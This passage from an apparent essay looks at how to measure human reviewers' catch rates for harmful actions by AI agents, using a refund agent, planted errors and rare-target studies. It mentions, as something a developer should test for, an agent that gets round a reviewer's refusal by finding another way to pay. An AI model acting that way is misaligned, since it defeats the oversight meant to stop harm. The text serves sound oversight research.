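They may also make the opposite mistake. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that decide easy cases themselves and pass hard ones to a person, which can give people a very lopsided mix of cases. In an experiment without feedback, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. They correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and only 62% when they made up 90%. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long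 run of identical answers. A refund reviewer with the same expectation might cancel good refunds because she has approved so many in a row.

Both findings are reasons to test reviewers with errors about as frequent as they are in real work. The shop's reviewer normally sees six harmful refunds among 300, or 2%, and the planted errors raise this to 3%. Planting 50 a day would finish the test in four days, but 11% of the refunds she saw would then be harmful, and she might do much better than usual.

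For very rare hazards, a realistic test would take too long. If one permission prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, planting 29 dangerous ones at that rate takes 290,000 prompts, or more than 11 working years for someone who answers 100 a day. The company would have to plant errors more often, then adjust the result for the higher miss rate expected at work. The mammogram study, where misses were 2.5 times as common in the clinic, offers a rough guide. By that ratio, a reviewer who missed 10% of errors in a test with frequent errors might miss 25% at work, which would lower her risk reduction factor from 10 to 4.

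Planting errors can also change the catch rate. Becker and colleagues asked people to search for a rare T or a rare O among similar letters, and added displays that always contained a target. In one version, detection rose from 68% to 76%. But when every added target was a T, people got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. If the shop plants only wrong-account refunds, its reviewer may get better at catching those but not duplicate refunds. The measured rate would then apply only to the planted kind of error, and only while the planting continues. All of these experiments used images, so the effects could be larger or smaller for text or computer commands.

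### Designs that might raise the figures

Qazi and colleagues followed their trial of flawed diagnostic advice with one that tested warning cues. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

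That gain is worthwhile, but it is in diagnostic scores, not catch rates. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on those. A reviewer whose catch rate rose from 50% to 65% would cut the errors that get through by a factor of 2.9 instead of 2. The gain requires running three more models on every case, and some of it comes from those models rather than the physician. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

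A reviewer could also decide before she sees the AI's answer. At the shop, she would look up the right account in the order record before seeing which one the agent had chosen. Liu and Gao cite experiments in which deciding first made people rely less on wrong AI advice, and Swain and Guttmann expected checks that require active work to miss far fewer errors than routine ones. But if deciding first makes each refund take three times as long, she can review only 100 a day instead of 300. Suppose those 100 include four of the ten harmful refunds, and she catches 80% of the four, with 90% of those catches in time. She then prevents 29% of the harm, hardly more than before.

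Changing the question may help less than it first appears. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item most like the target in every display, and the tendency to miss rare targets disappeared. The tendency returned in a later experiment that also asked whether the chosen item was the target. A reviewer who picks out the day's most suspicious refund faces a similar second question, because they still have to decide whether to cancel it.

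Reviewing a plan takes less attention than reviewing every step. A manager could approve one plan to refund everyone whose parcel arrived late last week instead of reading 200 refunds. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but nobody has published how often they catch harmful ones. The manager would also miss a wrong account number that the agent entered while carrying out a sound plan. The shop could add software that allows payments only to the card used for the order, but it should credit that protection to the software.

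A delay before refunds are paid, with a button to cancel them, only helps the reviewer's catches come in time. In the first test, it could raise the share of catches made in time from 90% to 100%, but the factor would still be 1.4. If the reviewer previously saw refunds only after the bank had paid them, the same delay would raise the factor from 1 to 1.4. These figures are calculated and have not been tested in a trial, and customers would have to wait for their money. Making the reviewer wait a few seconds before she can click seems less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research team to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

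The evidence on adding a second reviewer is mixed, and much depends on how the two opinions are combined. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven people did slightly worse. Simple probability predicts this, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

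The shop could instead let either of two reviewers cancel a refund. If each misses half of the errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 25% of the errors, which reduces the number that get through by a factor of 4. If their mistakes are highly dependent, Swain and Guttmann's formula gives 37.5%, a reduction by a factor of 2.7. The shop would have to pay two people, and they would cancel more legitimate refunds.

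Epping and colleagues got a much better result with larger groups in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When nine people each gave a yes-or-no answer, the majority missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous, and the researchers used cells with known answers to correct for people's tendency to guess too low, both individually and as a group. With nine corrected estimates per cell, the groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, an 11-fold reduction compared with no check, and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Few companies would pay nine people to check a refund, but some might do so for a decision where a mistake could kill someone.

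### Whether there are too many tasks to test

Critics could object that this procedure suits a refund agent but not general-purpose AI, which can make too many kinds of mistake for anyone to test. Grouping similar mistakes helps, but the number of drills rises quickly with the number of groups. For the example plant with 130 alarms, Bridges calculates that each of ten groups would need 91 drills a year, which raises the total from 131 to 910. He also says that a plant cannot count a response as a protection layer in this kind of analysis if the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault. A person using a general-purpose assistant may often be in that position.

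A shop whose AI agent can only pay refunds needs to know how well its own reviewer stops particular errors by that agent, not how well human oversight of the model works in general. It can test her on the most important errors and claim no credit for the rest. Suppose the tested errors account for 60% of the expected harm and she stops 90% of them. Her review then cuts the expected harm from those errors by a factor of 10 and the agent's total expected harm by a factor of about 2.2.

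This reply works for the refund agent only because the shop has limited what the agent can do. If the shop later lets it write to customers, the agent could reveal one customer's address to another, and the reviewer has earned no credit for stopping that. The objection still holds for an assistant that people can ask for anything. No one can list all the hazards of such an assistant, so no one can plant a representative set of errors, and an analyst should assume a factor of 1.

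### What a developer can claim

The company that developed the shop's model does not know how many refunds the reviewer handles, how well she knows the job, or whether the shop employs a reviewer at all. But it can test how reliably the agent asks before it pays a refund, whether it waits for the answer, and whether a refusal stops the payment or the agent finds another way to make it. These results support the claims that harmful actions reach a person and that the person's decision takes effect, but they don't show that the person will make the right decision.

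A developer can also publish catch rates from its own experiments, as Anthropic did for permission prompts. These rates are generic data for the shop. Bridges considers a plant's own measurements the strongest evidence and says analysts would not normally override them with generic figures. A developer's figure could help the shop decide whether a reviewer is worth trying, but it would still have to test her.

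A developer also cannot use one careful customer's result to justify weaker protections in the model. Suppose ten shops use the model equally, one has a reviewer who prevents 90% of the harm, and the other nine have no reviewer. Human review then prevents 9% of the total harm, reducing it by a factor of 1.1. If the developer relaxed the model's own checks because of the careful shop, the other nine would have less protection and nothing to replace it. If the careful shop also weakened its own safeguards because of its reviewer, the developer and the shop would both be counting the same risk reduction.

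Some products have no deploying organisation that could run a test. Someone who installs a coding agent at home won't plant dangerous commands for herself, so the developer would have to run the test on a sample of users who consent. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the nearest equivalent so far.

Developers could make testing much easier for everyone else by supplying the errors. They see failures across many customers and could release a new set of realistic errors with each version of a model. But a developer that wanted oversight to look effective could choose easy errors, so someone else should approve the set. Aviation has a precedent for this too. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the library of fictional threat images approved for use on airport screening equipment.
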